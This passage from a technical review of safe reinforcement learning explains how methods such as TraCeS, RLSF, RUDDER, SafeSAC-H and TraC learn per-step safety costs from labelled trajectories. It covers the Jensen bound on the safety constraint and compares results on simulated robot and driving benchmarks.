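TraCeS calculates the credits with two small networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder is a GRU with two layers of four units each. At each step, it uses the state and action to update the summary vector from $h_t$ to $h_{t+1}$. The decoder, an ordinary network with two layers of 64 units, receives both vectors, so it can compare the summary before and after the step.

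The decoder doesn't output the credit directly. It outputs two numbers, $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$, and the program draws

$$U_t=e^{\mu_t+\sigma_t\epsilon_t},\qquad \ln\hat P^{\Delta}_t=-U_t,$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is noise from a standard normal distribution. $U_t$ has a log-normal distribution, so it is always positive. The credit $e^{-U_t}$ therefore lies between 0 and 1, and the predicted safe probability can never rise during a run. If $\mu_t$ is −4.6, a typical $U_t$ is 0.01 and the credit is 0.99. If $\mu_t$ is 0.19, a typical $U_t$ is 1.2 and the credit is 0.30. The other number, $\sigma_t$, sets how widely the draws vary, which TraCeS later uses to choose runs for labelling.

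The program also raises any log-credit below −7 to −7, so no credit is smaller than about 0.0009. Without this clamp, the sum over a run of 1,000 steps could become extremely negative and make training unstable. Even with the clamp, one step at −7 pushes the probability that the run is safe below 0.1%. Low, Gong and Kumar also tried a clamp of −10 on four tasks, and the policies' average true cost stayed within the limit on all of them.

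TraCeS applies the cross-entropy loss to each labelled prefix. A run with 50 labels gives the estimator 50 products to match, which narrows down where the probability has to drop. After training on existing data and before any policy learning, the estimator classified 89–97% of held-out labels correctly, depending on the task.

### Where the credit falls

In the simulated tasks, each step has a hidden true cost of 0 or 1, and a run becomes unsafe when its total passes 25. After training, Low, Gong and Kumar used these true costs to check the surrogate costs the model assigned to steps. They divided the average surrogate cost on steps with no true cost by the average over all steps. This ratio would be 1 if the model spread the surrogate cost evenly. The ratios they report are below 1, so steps with no true cost received less than an even share.

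They then averaged the surrogate cost over five-step windows around the moment when the true total first crossed the limit, and divided each average by the average for the whole run. The ratio was highest near the crossing. In three further tasks, with a ball, a car and a four-legged robot, it was mostly well above 1.

The evidence from the ball and the car is weaker because those tasks had a label every five steps, which was nearly enough to locate the crossing without the estimator. The four-legged robot had a label only every 20 steps, so the estimator had to narrow down when the crossing happened.

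Sparser labels make this harder. With 1,000 labelled runs of the walking robot Walker2d, increasing the gap between labels from 20 to 100 steps raised the policy's average true cost from 22.6 to 28.0, above the limit, and lowered its reward. The four-legged robot did no worse with the wider gap. Low, Gong and Kumar suggest that a good walking policy operates close to the limit, where small errors in credit matter more. With 5,000 labelled runs and a single label at the end of each, the average cost exceeded the limit on two of four tasks, reaching twice the limit on one.

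All of these tests use a cap on a total, so they don't show whether TraCeS would assign credit to the right step under a rule like the server room's, where the same hot reading is harmless or harmful depending on the reading before it.

### Why a credit is not a true cost

Low, Gong and Kumar warn that the credits are surrogates for controlling an agent and do not recover the hidden cost. With the cap of 25, for example, each of the first 26 costly steps has a true cost of 1. A perfect estimator, however, would give a safe probability of 1 until the 26th and 0 afterwards, so the whole surrogate cost would fall on that step, which fits the labels but differs from the true cost.

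The credits depend on the cap used to label the trajectories, so a new cap requires new labels. With the true cost, a designer could tighten the cap from 25 to 10 by changing one number. A surrogate cost of 1.2 is also not measured in a unit such as seconds outside the lane.

A step can get a low credit without having caused the violation, because TraCeS gives low credits to steps that are much more common in unsafe runs than in safe ones. If a robot usually stumbles before it breaks something, the stumble may get part of the blame even if it didn't cause the damage. A harmful step that also occurs in many safe runs may get almost no blame, as happens with each of the first 25 costly steps under the cap.

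### Giving every step the label of its run

In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) describe RLSF, which starts from a similar product but has no summary vector. They assume that every state and action is either safe or unsafe regardless of history, and that a segment is unsafe if any of its steps is unsafe.

Fitting the product directly made the gradients unstable in long segments, because the product becomes tiny. If an untrained model gives each of 500 steps a probability of 0.5, the product is about $10^{-151}$. Chirra and colleagues therefore replace the term $1-\prod_t p_t$ in the loss with $\prod_t(1-p_t)$. In effect, every step receives the label of its segment, and the problem becomes ordinary classification with some wrong labels. TraCeS keeps the original loss and relies on sums of logarithms, the clamp and shorter labelled prefixes.

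The best estimate under RLSF's loss is a simple ratio of frequencies:

$$p(s,a)=\frac{d_g(s,a)}{d_g(s,a)+d_b(s,a)},$$

where $d_g$ and $d_b$ measure how often the state and action occur in safe and unsafe segments. RLSF sets the cost to 1 if this ratio is below one half and to 0 otherwise. A truly unsafe step never occurs in a correctly labelled safe segment, so its ratio is 0. A harmless step that occurs 30 times in safe segments and 10 times in unsafe ones gets 0.75, which is correct. If it occurs 10 times in safe segments and 40 times in unsafe ones, it gets 0.2, and RLSF wrongly treats it as unsafe.

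With correct labels and enough data, the learned cost is never lower than the true cost, so a policy that keeps the learned cost within the limit also keeps the true cost within it. But overestimating the cost makes the policy too cautious. Chirra and colleagues tried raising the limit to compensate, which improved performance on one task. With a raised limit, the guarantee holds only if the increase is no larger than the overestimate, which is unknown.

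RLSF would be very cautious in the server room. Suppose it sees each of the 16 possible four-step runs once. Only 10 of the 32 hot steps are in safe runs, a ratio of 0.31, so RLSF would mark every hot step as unsafe. With a limit of zero, it would then allow only one of the eight safe runs, the one with no hot steps. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because RLSF judges each step only by that step's own reading.

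RLSF did well with one label for the whole run on tasks that restrict a robot's position or speed, where its assumptions held. Its Walker2d policies, for example, broke the rule on 0.05% of steps and earned about 94% of the reward of the best policy trained with the true cost. But in the driving tasks and in those where a robot has to avoid small obstacles, Chirra and colleagues used segments of a single step, so the evaluator had to label every step instead of the algorithm dividing one label among them. Contact with an obstacle was too brief to find in a long segment, and the untrained driving policy was so unsafe that every long segment would have been labelled unsafe.

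### Sharing out a total

Researchers who study delayed rewards face the same problem, except that each run has a total reward instead of a safe or unsafe label. RUDDER trains a recurrent network to predict that total at every step, and gives each step the change in the prediction. Suppose a robot earns 10 if a parcel arrives intact and 0 otherwise. The prediction starts at 0, rises to 6 after the first step, stays there after the second, drops to 1 when the robot lets the parcel fall and ends at 0. The four steps receive 6, 0, −5 and −1, which add up to the actual reward of 0. Because every run keeps its total, the best policies stay the same.

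RUDDER's differences are the additive counterpart of TraCeS's ratios, but RUDDER predicts how a run will end, while $p_t$ is the probability that the run has not gone wrong so far. In the server room, RUDDER's prediction could change as soon as the controller lets in too much warm air. If every prefix is labeled, $p_t$ should stay high until the second hot reading. The critic then still has to connect that reading to the air flow, but the delay is only a few steps instead of a whole day.

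Arjona-Medina and colleagues also explain why they measure how much each step contributes to the prediction rather than how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in the step. The 2023 planner used sensitivity and received almost no gradient when the classifier was nearly certain. Measuring contribution with a ratio or a difference avoids this problem. For example, a step that lowers the safe probability from 0.99 to 0.0001 has a surrogate cost of 9.2 before clamping, even though the classifier is almost certain after it.

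RUDDER has a problem called explaining away. If a late state reveals what happened earlier, the network can predict the outcome from that state and ignore the steps that caused the outcome. For example, if an alarm light stays on after the servers overheat, the network could predict the outcome from the light at the last step alone. On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned much faster than standard methods. It also improved scores on Atari games, most of all where rewards came late.

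Calculating the differences only after training can give poor results. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) tested this on tasks where the reward depends on history. In multiple-instance learning, a model receives one label for a bag of items and must infer each item's contribution. Here the bag is a run, the items are its steps, and the label is the total reward. In one task, an agent must collect a key before a treasure is worth anything, but its state contains only its position.

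| Model | Error in the total | Error per step |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.76 | 0.011 |
| Memory, step rewards calculated afterwards as differences | 0.36 | 0.010 |
| Memory, step rewards learned and added up during training | 0.49 | 0.002 |
| The same, with the current state and action passed directly to the output | 0.39 | 0.001 |

The errors are averages of squared differences. The model that calculated differences afterwards predicted the total best, but its step rewards were almost as bad as those of the model without memory. Early and colleagues think this is because training never used the step rewards. A network that has to be right only at the end of a run can make almost any prediction halfway through. This result supports the design of both safety models, which calculate a factor for each step during training and multiply the factors to get the prediction. It also suggests that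 high accuracy on whole runs is weak evidence of accuracy on individual steps. The comparison with safety labels is imperfect, though, because a total reward contains more information than "safe" or "unsafe".

*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes two simpler ways to divide a total among steps. One gives every step an equal share, and the other learns step rewards whose sum matches the total. Randomized return decomposition, a compromise between the two, fits the total using a random selection of steps, which saves computation but makes the estimates less accurate.

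*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) applies return decomposition to safety. An expert marks the first unsafe step in a recorded run. That run gets a total cost of 1, and a safe run gets 0. The method spreads each run's cost over its steps without changing the total, then trains a policy. As with the three-value counter for the server room, the average total cost equals the share of unsafe runs, so a required safe rate of 0.9 becomes a cost limit of 0.1. For the server-room rule, however, the cost assigned to each step would have to depend on history, because no cost on single readings can express the rule.

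### Choosing which runs to label

As the policy changes, it produces runs unlike those the estimator learned from, so TraCeS needs new labels throughout training. To save work for the annotator, it asks for labels on the runs whose total surrogate cost is most uncertain relative to its size. It measures this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean:

$$\mathrm{CV}=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_t \mathrm{Var}[\tilde C_t]}}{\sum_t \mathbb{E}[\tilde C_t]} .$$

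The variances and means come from the decoder's $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ for that run. The variances can be added because the program draws the noise separately for each step. Suppose the standard deviation of every step's cost equals its mean. The CV is then 1 if one step accounts for the whole cost of a run, but only 0.1 if 100 steps share the cost equally, because the random errors largely cancel. The measure therefore favours runs in which a few uncertain steps make up most of the cost, which are also the runs where a label can give the most information about a single step.

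TraCeS retrains the estimator once it has at least 20 newly chosen runs, and mixes in older labelled runs so that the estimator stays accurate on them. Low, Gong and Kumar compared CV selection with random selection on 12 tasks, using 1,000 labelled runs for each. With random selection, the average cost exceeded the limit on two tasks, a hopping robot and a rolling ball, while CV selection kept it within the limit on all 12. CV selection earned a higher reward on eight of the other ten tasks, but most of these differences were small compared with the variation between training runs. Low, Gong and Kumar describe the two difficult tasks as having large, concentrated violations in early runs, so careful selection seems to matter mainly for tasks of that kind.

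The CV depends on the estimator's own measure of its uncertainty. If the estimator is wrong about an unfamiliar kind of run, $\sigma_t$ may still be small, and nobody will be asked to check the run. RLSF selects runs by novelty instead. It groups similar states together, counts how often each group has appeared in labelled runs, and requests labels for a run that contains enough states from groups that have never appeared there. In Chirra and colleagues' comparison, this worked better than selecting runs at random or by the classifier's uncertainty, and it used about 1,950 queries on average, against a budget of 2,000 for the other methods. It also requests fewer labels as the agent's behaviour becomes familiar. But novelty sampling ignores history as well, so it misses a run that visits only familiar states in a new and dangerous order.

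## How does an agent learn a safe policy without a model of its environment?

A safety model that produces a cost for every step lets an agent learn by trial and error alone. The agent runs its policy, looks up the cost of each step and trains a critic on those costs, so nobody has to supply equations for the environment. The designer wants a minimum share of runs to be safe. The model predicts that share by multiplying the per-step credits within each run and averaging the products across runs, but critics and Lagrange multipliers require an average of sums.

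### From a product to a sum

Let $\hat p(\tau)$ be the predicted probability that a run is safe, which is the product of its credits. In terms of the surrogate costs $\tilde C_t$, the requirement is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[\hat p(\tau)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[e^{-\sum_t \tilde C_t}\Big]\ge d .$$

Taking logarithms of both sides doesn't produce a sum, because the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. By Jensen's inequality, however, it is never smaller, since the curve of the logarithm bends downwards:

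$$\ln \mathbb{E}\big[\hat p(\tau)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \hat p(\tau)\big]=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \tilde C_t\Big].$$

A policy that keeps the right-hand side at or above $\ln d$ therefore meets the original requirement too. Low and Kumar used this step in 2024, and Low, Gong and Kumar used it again in TraCeS. Both methods train the agent on the constraint

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \tilde C_t\Big]\le -\ln d ,$$

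which means an average total of at most 0.105 for a required safe rate of 0.9. If the state includes the summary vector, this is an ordinary constrained Markov decision process.

The inequality applies only to predicted safety, so the current policy can satisfy it and still be unsafe too often if the safety model overestimates how safe the policy's runs are.

### How strict the bound is

Two runs with safe probabilities of 0.99 and 0.81 average exactly 0.9, but their average surrogate cost is 0.110, slightly over the limit of 0.105. The gap is much wider when the predictions are further apart. If nine runs in ten have a safe probability of 1 and the tenth has 0.001, the average probability is just over 0.9, but the average surrogate cost is 0.69, more than six times the limit. An unsafe run with a safe probability of 0.001 has a surrogate cost of 6.91, so the policy can meet the limit only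 if such runs make up at most $0.105/6.91$, or about 1.5%, of the total.

The same calculation for other predictions, with every safe run scoring 1, gives these limits on the share of unsafe runs:

| Safe probability predicted for an unsafe run | Surrogate cost | Original requirement | Limit on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 20% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 11% | 4.6% |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 10% | 1.5% |
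| 0.000001 | 13.82 | 10% | 0.8% |

A more confident safety model thus makes the constraint stricter, even though the designer has asked for the same safe rate. Safe runs also add to the cost. A safe run that scores 0.95 has a cost of 0.051, about half of the limit. In a run of 1,000 steps, the average credit has to be about 0.9999 to stay within the limit, because a credit of 0.999 at every step adds up to a cost of 1.

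Low, Gong and Kumar give an upper bound on the gap between the two sides of Jensen's inequality. If no run has a predicted probability below $\epsilon$, then

$$\ln \mathbb{E}[\hat p]-\mathbb{E}[\ln \hat p]\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

The proof approximates the logarithm by a straight line at the average prediction. The error of this approximation grows with the squared distance from the average, which is why the variance appears in the bound. It also grows with the curvature of the logarithm, which is at most $1/\epsilon^2$. The proof uses this maximum for every run, which makes the bound very loose. In the example with nine safe runs in ten, the true gap is 0.59 and the bound is about 45,000.

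The bound is even looser for long runs. TraCeS clamps the log-credit of each step at −7, so the lowest possible probability for a run of 1,000 steps is $e^{-7000}$. The factor in front of the variance is then about $10^{6080}$, although the gap can never exceed 7,000, the highest surrogate cost such a run can have. The theorem guarantees that the gap is finite and disappears when all runs have the same prediction, but its bound is too large to be useful for the benchmark tasks.

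The gap disappears only as the policy approaches a safe rate of 100%. Low, Gong and Kumar expect it to shrink during training, as the estimator becomes more stable and the variance falls, but better estimation alone doesn't close it. Even an estimator that is always certain and always right has a variance of $0.9\times0.1=0.09$ on a policy with a safe rate of 0.9.

The strictness leaves room for the model's errors. If the policy keeps the predicted share of unsafe runs at 1.5%, the model can miss violations in another 5% of runs and the true safe rate is still above 90%. However, the agent earns less reward because it avoids some behaviour that the designer would have accepted.

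Discounting works in the other direction, because it shrinks costs that come late in a run. An early version of TraCeS multiplies the surrogate cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, which keeps the sum finite in an endless run. With the published discount factor of 0.99, a surrogate cost of 7 at step 500 shrinks to 0.046, so a policy that broke the rule at step 500 in every run would satisfy the discounted constraint. The guarantee from Jensen's inequality holds only for the undiscounted total, so a designer should use that total to check the policy and adjust the multiplier.

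### Two critics and a policy with memory

Low and Kumar's algorithm of 2024, SafeSAC-H, extends Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that reuses old experience and encourages the policy to vary its actions. They derive it by treating control as a problem of inference. At each step, they imagine two yes-or-no signals. The probability of a "yes" is $e^{r_t}$ for the reward signal, where $r_t$ is the step's reward, and the safety model's prediction for the safety signal. They then look for the policy whose runs come closest to the runs one would expect if every signal were a "yes". This leads to the objective

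$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t+\ln \hat P(\psi_t=1\mid s_t,h_t,a_t)-\ln\pi(a_t\mid s_t,h_t)\Big].$$

The logarithm of the safe probability works like a second reward, close to zero for a safe step and strongly negative for a dangerous one. The last term favours varied actions. Because reward and safety can have very different scales, the algorithm multiplies the safety term by the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ and the last term by a separate weight.

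SafeSAC-H learns a critic for each kind of reward. The reward critic $Q_R$ predicts future reward plus the bonus for variety, and the safety critic satisfies

$$Q_\psi(s_t,h_t,a_t)=\ln \hat P(\psi_t=1\mid s_t,h_t,a_t)+\mathbb{E}\big[Q_\psi(s_{t+1},h_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big].$$

Each critic consists of two networks, and the policy update uses the lower of their estimates, which for safety is the more pessimistic one. Low and Kumar's pseudocode has the probability where this equation has its logarithm, so anyone reimplementing the method should check which the program uses.

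The critics and the policy receive the summary vector $h$. Since the safety model computes $h_{t+1}$ from $s_t$, $h_t$ and $a_t$, the pair $(s,h)$ can serve as an enlarged state, much like the temperature and the counter in the server room. Low and Kumar prove that the usual policy gradient formula also holds for this enlarged state. The designer doesn't have to decide what $h$ should record, because the safety model has already learned that from the labels.

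Suppose a robot may be outside a marked zone for at most three of the last 20 steps. Stepping out now would earn 3 extra units of reward. It has a safety value of −5 if the robot has used up its allowance and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is 2. With memory, the robot steps out only when it has some allowance left, because otherwise the penalty of 2 × 5 = 10 outweighs the gain. Without memory, the critic can learn only one safety value for stepping out from this position. If the allowance is used up on one visit in ten, that value is −0.5 and the penalty is 1, so the robot steps out every time and breaks the rule on a tenth of its visits. Raising $\lambda$ above 6 would prevent this, but the robot would then stay inside even when it was allowed to step out.

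To reduce the new experience an agent needs, Low and Kumar fill the algorithm's replay buffer, its store of past steps, with the runs on which they trained the safety model. They pass these runs through the safety model again to add $h$ and the predicted safe probability to each stored step. An agent can then learn about safety from old data recorded without these values.

The algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ by comparing the average log-probability of recent steps with a target, $\ln d$ divided by the number of steps in a run. With 1,000 steps and a required safe rate $d$ of 0.9, the target is about −0.0001 per step. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ if the average is −0.002, for example, and lowers it if the average is closer to zero than the target. Using a sum lets the algorithm estimate the average from a sample of single steps, whereas a product would require complete runs. The algorithm uses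 only recent steps because the policy may behave differently now than when it produced the older ones.

### Nine tasks with rules about the past

Low and Kumar tested SafeSAC-H on nine simulated tasks, each with a rule that neither the agent nor the safety model received.

| Task | What earns reward | What a safe run requires |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | Moving forward quickly | Average speed over the last 50 steps stays below a threshold |
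| Hopper | Moving forward quickly | Moving average of vertical velocity stays below a threshold |
| HalfCheetah | Moving forward quickly | Moving average of forward velocity stays below a threshold |
| Circle, with a ball and with a car | Circling quickly | At most 15% of the last 20 steps outside the safety zone |
| Run, with a ball and with a car | Running forward quickly | The same zone rule, plus a speed limit |
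| Navigation | Approaching a goal | At most one step in a dangerous zone |
| Air conditioning | Keeping rooms in the desired range | Server room never too hot for two steps in a row |

A cost on single steps cannot express most of these rules. For example, a run is unsafe if it has four exits within 20 steps, but not if they are spread over 200 steps. For each task, the safety model learned the rule from about 400,000 labelled runs of an ordinary SAC agent. Low and Kumar then trained each method ten times and, at regular intervals, tested it on 100 new runs, using the true rule to judge safety. They aimed for 90% of runs to be safe.

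On the walking robots and the zone tasks, SafeSAC-H converged on safe policies that still earned good reward. Unconstrained SAC earned more but soon became unsafe. On Walker2D and Hopper, SafeSAC-H earned more reward than SAC during the first 200,000 steps. Low and Kumar attribute this to the replayed experience, which SAC did not have, so the early lead is weak evidence for the safety method.

Low and Kumar compare SafeSAC-H only with SAC and with altered versions of itself, not with a conventional safe reinforcement learning algorithm. They argue that existing safe algorithms can't handle unknown rules that depend on history. But a designer who knew that speed was the problem could have put a cost on every fast step and trained a standard algorithm. It is therefore unclear how much more reward an agent can earn with the learned rule than with this crude cost.

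### Removing the memory or the bound

One variant, SafeSAC-NoH, does not give the summary vector to the policy or the critics, although its safety model still uses the vector to compute the step probabilities. SafeSAC-H did better on Walker2D, Hopper and the circling car, but SafeSAC-NoH performed decently on almost all tasks.

Low and Kumar suggest that the current state often reveals something about the history. For example, a robot that is moving fast now was probably moving fast a moment ago. A policy without memory can also comply by being stricter than the rule requires, for instance by staying below the speed threshold at every step. Memory helps most when the agent can earn reward by coming close to the limit and then backing off in time.

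The other version, SafeSAC-NonLB, adjusts $\lambda$ using the original product instead of the bound. It fell short of the 90% target on every task. Low and Kumar conclude that it sets $\lambda$ too low and gives too much weight to reward. The lack of a safety margin may be part of the reason. Under the original requirement, $\lambda$ stops rising once the predicted safe rate reaches 90%, so a few violations the model doesn't predict are enough to push the true rate below the target. Low and Kumar didn't test this explanation, which they could have done, for example, by giving SafeSAC-NonLB a target of 98%.

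### Training on fresh runs

TraCeS uses a different learning algorithm, PPO-Lagrangian, which combines Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) with a Lagrange multiplier. The 2023 planner also used PPO for its reward. PPO-Lagrangian learns only from runs of the current policy, so it can't reuse a large store of old runs, but its estimates always reflect the agent's current behavior.

In each round, the agent produces a batch of runs with its current policy. The violation estimator computes the surrogate cost of every step, after an update if new labels have arrived. The program adjusts $\lambda$, trains the critics and then changes the policy. An action becomes more likely if

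$$A_R(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\,A_{\tilde C}(s_t,h_t,a_t)$$

is positive. Here $A_R$ measures how much more reward followed the action than the reward critic had predicted, and $A_{\tilde C}$ does the same for the surrogate cost.

The policy and the cost critic receive $h$, while the reward critic receives only the state. Low, Gong and Kumar justify this by noting that the reward in their tasks depends only on the current state and action. Future reward does depend on $h$, because the policy uses $h$ to choose later actions, but the researchers found that giving $h$ to the reward critic made no material difference. The estimator is small and added only 4% to the training time in their two measurements.

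Before policy training, Low, Gong and Kumar pretrain the estimator on recorded runs from a public collection described in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They also recommend this for reproducing their results with the released code. Pretraining isn't essential, however. With a randomly initialised estimator, the average cost stayed within the limit on all four tasks they tried, but rewards were 2–18% lower than in the main experiments.

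Lagrange multipliers can make the cost oscillate during training. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it is at its highest just when the policy complies. The policy then becomes overcautious, the multiplier falls, and the cost can climb again. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats training as a control loop and uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a technique that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. This reduced the oscillation in simulation. TraCeS uses the simple multiplier, but a designer could replace its update with a steadier one because TraCeS passes an ordinary per-step cost to the learning algorithm.

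### Results on twelve benchmark tasks

In the TraCeS experiments, which set a hidden limit of 25 costly steps per run, Low, Gong and Kumar compare four methods that are given different information. PPO-Lagrangian is an oracle because it receives the true cost and the limit. RLSF receives the limit and learns the cost. TraCeS and the cost-threshold baseline receive neither, and the baseline learns a cost for each step together with a threshold.

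Each cell gives the average reward and, after the slash, the average true cost over eight training runs, with 100 test runs for each.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian (oracle) | RLSF | Cost-threshold baseline | TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 46.6 / 21.5 | 41.9 / 1.6 | 40.2 / 25.3 | 43.2 / 16.2 |
| PointCircle2 | 41.7 / 29.1 | 39.9 / 2.6 | 40.2 / 22.7 | 41.1 / 19.8 |
| CarCircle1 | 18.3 / 23.5 | 14.3 / 33.8 | 18.0 / 28.2 | 17.4 / 11.3 |
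| CarCircle2 | 16.2 / 28.3 | 13.7 / 20.2 | 15.3 / 44.0 | 15.2 / 11.9 |
| Ant | 3,313 / 14.4 | 2,221 / 5.8 | 3,097 / 20.3 | 2,885 / 19.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008 / 2.1 | 2,469 / 0.5 | 2,624 / 99.7 | 2,372 / 22.4 |
| Hopper | 1,046 / 29.1 | 1,578 / 20.4 | 1,620 / 284.2 | 1,611 / 17.1 |
| Walker2d | 2,682 / 10.3 | 2,798 / 0.3 | 2,491 / 16.7 | 2,211 / 24.1 |

TraCeS is the only method with an average cost below 25 on all eight tasks. It also earns more reward than RLSF on six of them, although RLSF has the advantage of being given the limit.

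TraCeS does worse on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, where it earns less reward than both the oracle and RLSF and has a higher cost, so caution can't explain the lower reward. On Walker2d, RLSF earns 27% more with almost no cost. RLSF used 15,227 labelled runs, against 5,735 for TraCeS, but TraCeS still earned less when given 10,000, with a reward of 2,329. Even the cost-threshold baseline beats TraCeS on Ant and Walker2d, two of the three tasks where it stays within the limit.

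RLSF used more labelled runs than TraCeS on six of the eight tasks and fewer on the other two, which have a point robot. When Low, Gong and Kumar restricted TraCeS to 3,000 labelled runs on those two tasks, slightly fewer than RLSF had, its reward matched RLSF's on one and was 3% lower on the other.

The appendix adds four tasks in which a robot runs along an avenue between two boundaries. RLSF's published code doesn't support these tasks. CPPO-PID, a second oracle, updates the multiplier with a controller that also reacts to how fast the cost is changing.

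| Task | PPO-Lagrangian (oracle) | CPPO-PID (oracle) | Cost-threshold baseline | TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntRun | 684 / 25.4 | 676 / 22.6 | 655 / 33.3 | 591 / 21.4 |
| BallRun | 580 / 17.8 | 455 / 3.7 | 486 / 35.3 | 457 / 24.7 |
| CarRun | 578 / 22.0 | 568 / 14.8 | 569 / 13.3 | 568 / 23.3 |
| DroneRun | 459 / 33.2 | 450 / 10.2 | 446 / 18.1 | 440 / 13.6 |

TraCeS again stays within the limit on every task, but it earns 13% less reward than CPPO-PID on AntRun. On CarRun and DroneRun, the cost-threshold baseline also stays within the limit and earns slightly more reward than TraCeS.

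TraCeS stays within the cost limit on all twelve tasks without access to the true cost. PPO-Lagrangian, which uses the true cost, exceeds the limit on five tasks, and three other oracle methods exceed it on three to six. These oracle methods target an average cost equal to the limit of 25, so small errors easily push them over it. TraCeS targets a safe rate of 90%, and the bound makes that target stricter. An oracle method trained with a limit of 20 might comply just as often. The results are therefore good evidence that the surrogate cost in TraCeS can guide an agent, but weaker evidence that learning a cost is better than using the true one.

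Averages over training runs also hide some failures. On Walker2d, the average cost was 24.1 with a standard deviation of 3.9, so some of the eight policies probably exceeded 25.

Low, Gong and Kumar repeated the experiment on four tasks with a cost limit of 50, which changes the labels but not the method. With 5,000 labelled runs per task, average costs ranged from 38.9 to 49.9. The reward was similar to the oracle's on Hopper and higher on CarRun, where the oracle exceeded the limit, but it was 22% lower on Ant and 27% lower on AntRun.

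### A rule that ignores order

The rules in these twelve tasks are much simpler than those of 2024. According to *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), which uses the same families of tasks, an agent incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed threshold or leaves a safe region. The current state is enough to recognise either event. Whether a run is judged safe depends only on its total cost, so reordering its steps would not change the verdict.

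Low, Gong and Kumar describe the purpose of TraCeS as learning to avoid irreversible violations, such as a crash or an exceeded budget, and a cap on a total suits that purpose. The estimator has a recurrent memory, so it could in principle learn the server-room rule too. But the evidence that an agent can learn a policy for such a rule without a model of its environment comes from SafeSAC-H, which used 400,000 labelled runs per task. Nobody has shown that a few thousand runs are enough when the order of events matters.

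The reported scores don't match the training objective either, because TraCeS trains for a share of safe runs but the tables report an average cost. On BallRun, the average of 24.7 could mean that nearly every run has just under 25 costly steps, or that half of the runs have a cost of 20 and the other half 29.4, for a safe rate of 50%. The first possibility is plausible because surrogate costs are low until a run approaches the limit, so the agent has little incentive to avoid costly steps before then. Only the share of safe runs could show which is correct, and Low, Gong and Kumar don't report it for these tasks. Low and Kumar did report it in 2024, using the true rule.

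### Labels per run

The number of labelled runs understates the feedback that TraCeS receives, because each run has many labels. Walking and circling runs are labelled every 20 steps, which gives 50 labels per walking run and 25 per circling run. Runs in the avenue tasks are labelled every five steps, which gives 20 or 40 labels per run. For Walker2d, the 5,735 labelled runs have about 287,000 labels in total. The number of runs also leaves out the labels used for pretraining.

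A human annotator would have less work than this suggests, because marking when a run first became unsafe determines all its labels. Still, at one minute per run, the 5,735 runs would take about 96 hours, and the annotator would have to notice when the total passes 25. Judging only whether the whole run was acceptable is easier.

Low, Gong and Kumar tested this easier form of feedback on four tasks, with one label at the end of each of 5,000 runs. The table compares these results with their results from 1,000 runs with labels along the way. Each cell gives average reward and average true cost.

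| Task | 1,000 runs, labels along the way | 5,000 runs, one label at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,522 / 16.3 | 2,519 / 16.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,086 / 21.3 | 1,530 / 50.8 |
| AntRun | 494 / 23.0 | 518 / 26.6 |
| CarRun | 566 / 21.4 | 511 / 6.2 |

The Ant policy does no worse, although it has only a tenth as many labels. The CarRun policy becomes overcautious, and the AntRun policy slightly exceeds the limit. On HalfCheetah, the average cost is twice the limit with a standard deviation of 51.6, so the outcome varies widely between training runs. A designer who can collect only one verdict per run can't tell beforehand which outcome to expect, and would have to test the finished policy against the annotator's judgment before using it.

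## Can a safe policy be learned from a fixed set of labelled trajectories?

In simulation, policies trained only on recorded trajectories, an approach called offline reinforcement learning, often keep costs within the limit. However, the methods tested so far learn which states and actions are risky, not which sequences are. Offline learning is appealing because it doesn't require an untrained agent to act. Agents trained with SafeSAC-H and TraCeS learn what is unsafe partly by doing it, which is harmless in a simulator but unacceptable in a hospital or on a road. Hospitals already have treatment records to learn from, and car fleets have driving logs that include accidents.

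### Sorting trajectories into two sets

*Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (Gong, Kumar and Varakantham, 2024) describes TraC, a method that starts by selecting two sets of recorded runs. A run is safe if its total cost is within a limit, though a technician's verdicts could replace these totals. The desirable set contains the top $x\%$ of the safe runs, ranked by reward. The undesirable set contains all the unsafe runs and the bottom $y\%$ of the safe ones. In the driving tasks, $x$ was 25 and $y$ was 0, so three quarters of the safe runs were in neither set.

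TraC then trains the policy itself as the classifier. It first trains a reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, to imitate all the recorded runs, good and bad. The score of a run measures how much more likely the new policy is to take the recorded actions than the reference policy:

$$\psi(\tau)=\sum_t \gamma^t\,\alpha\,\ln\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}, \qquad P(\text{desirable})=\sigma\big(\psi(\tau)\big).$$

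Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\alpha$ scales the score. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and no discounting, a run of ten steps in which every action has become twice as likely has a score of $0.2\times10\times\ln 2\approx1.39$, so its probability of being desirable is 0.8. Training raises this probability for desirable runs and lowers it for undesirable ones. Minimising the log-probability of bad actions directly would be unstable, because a logarithm has no lower bound. With the classifier, the gradient from an undesirable run shrinks towards zero as its score falls.

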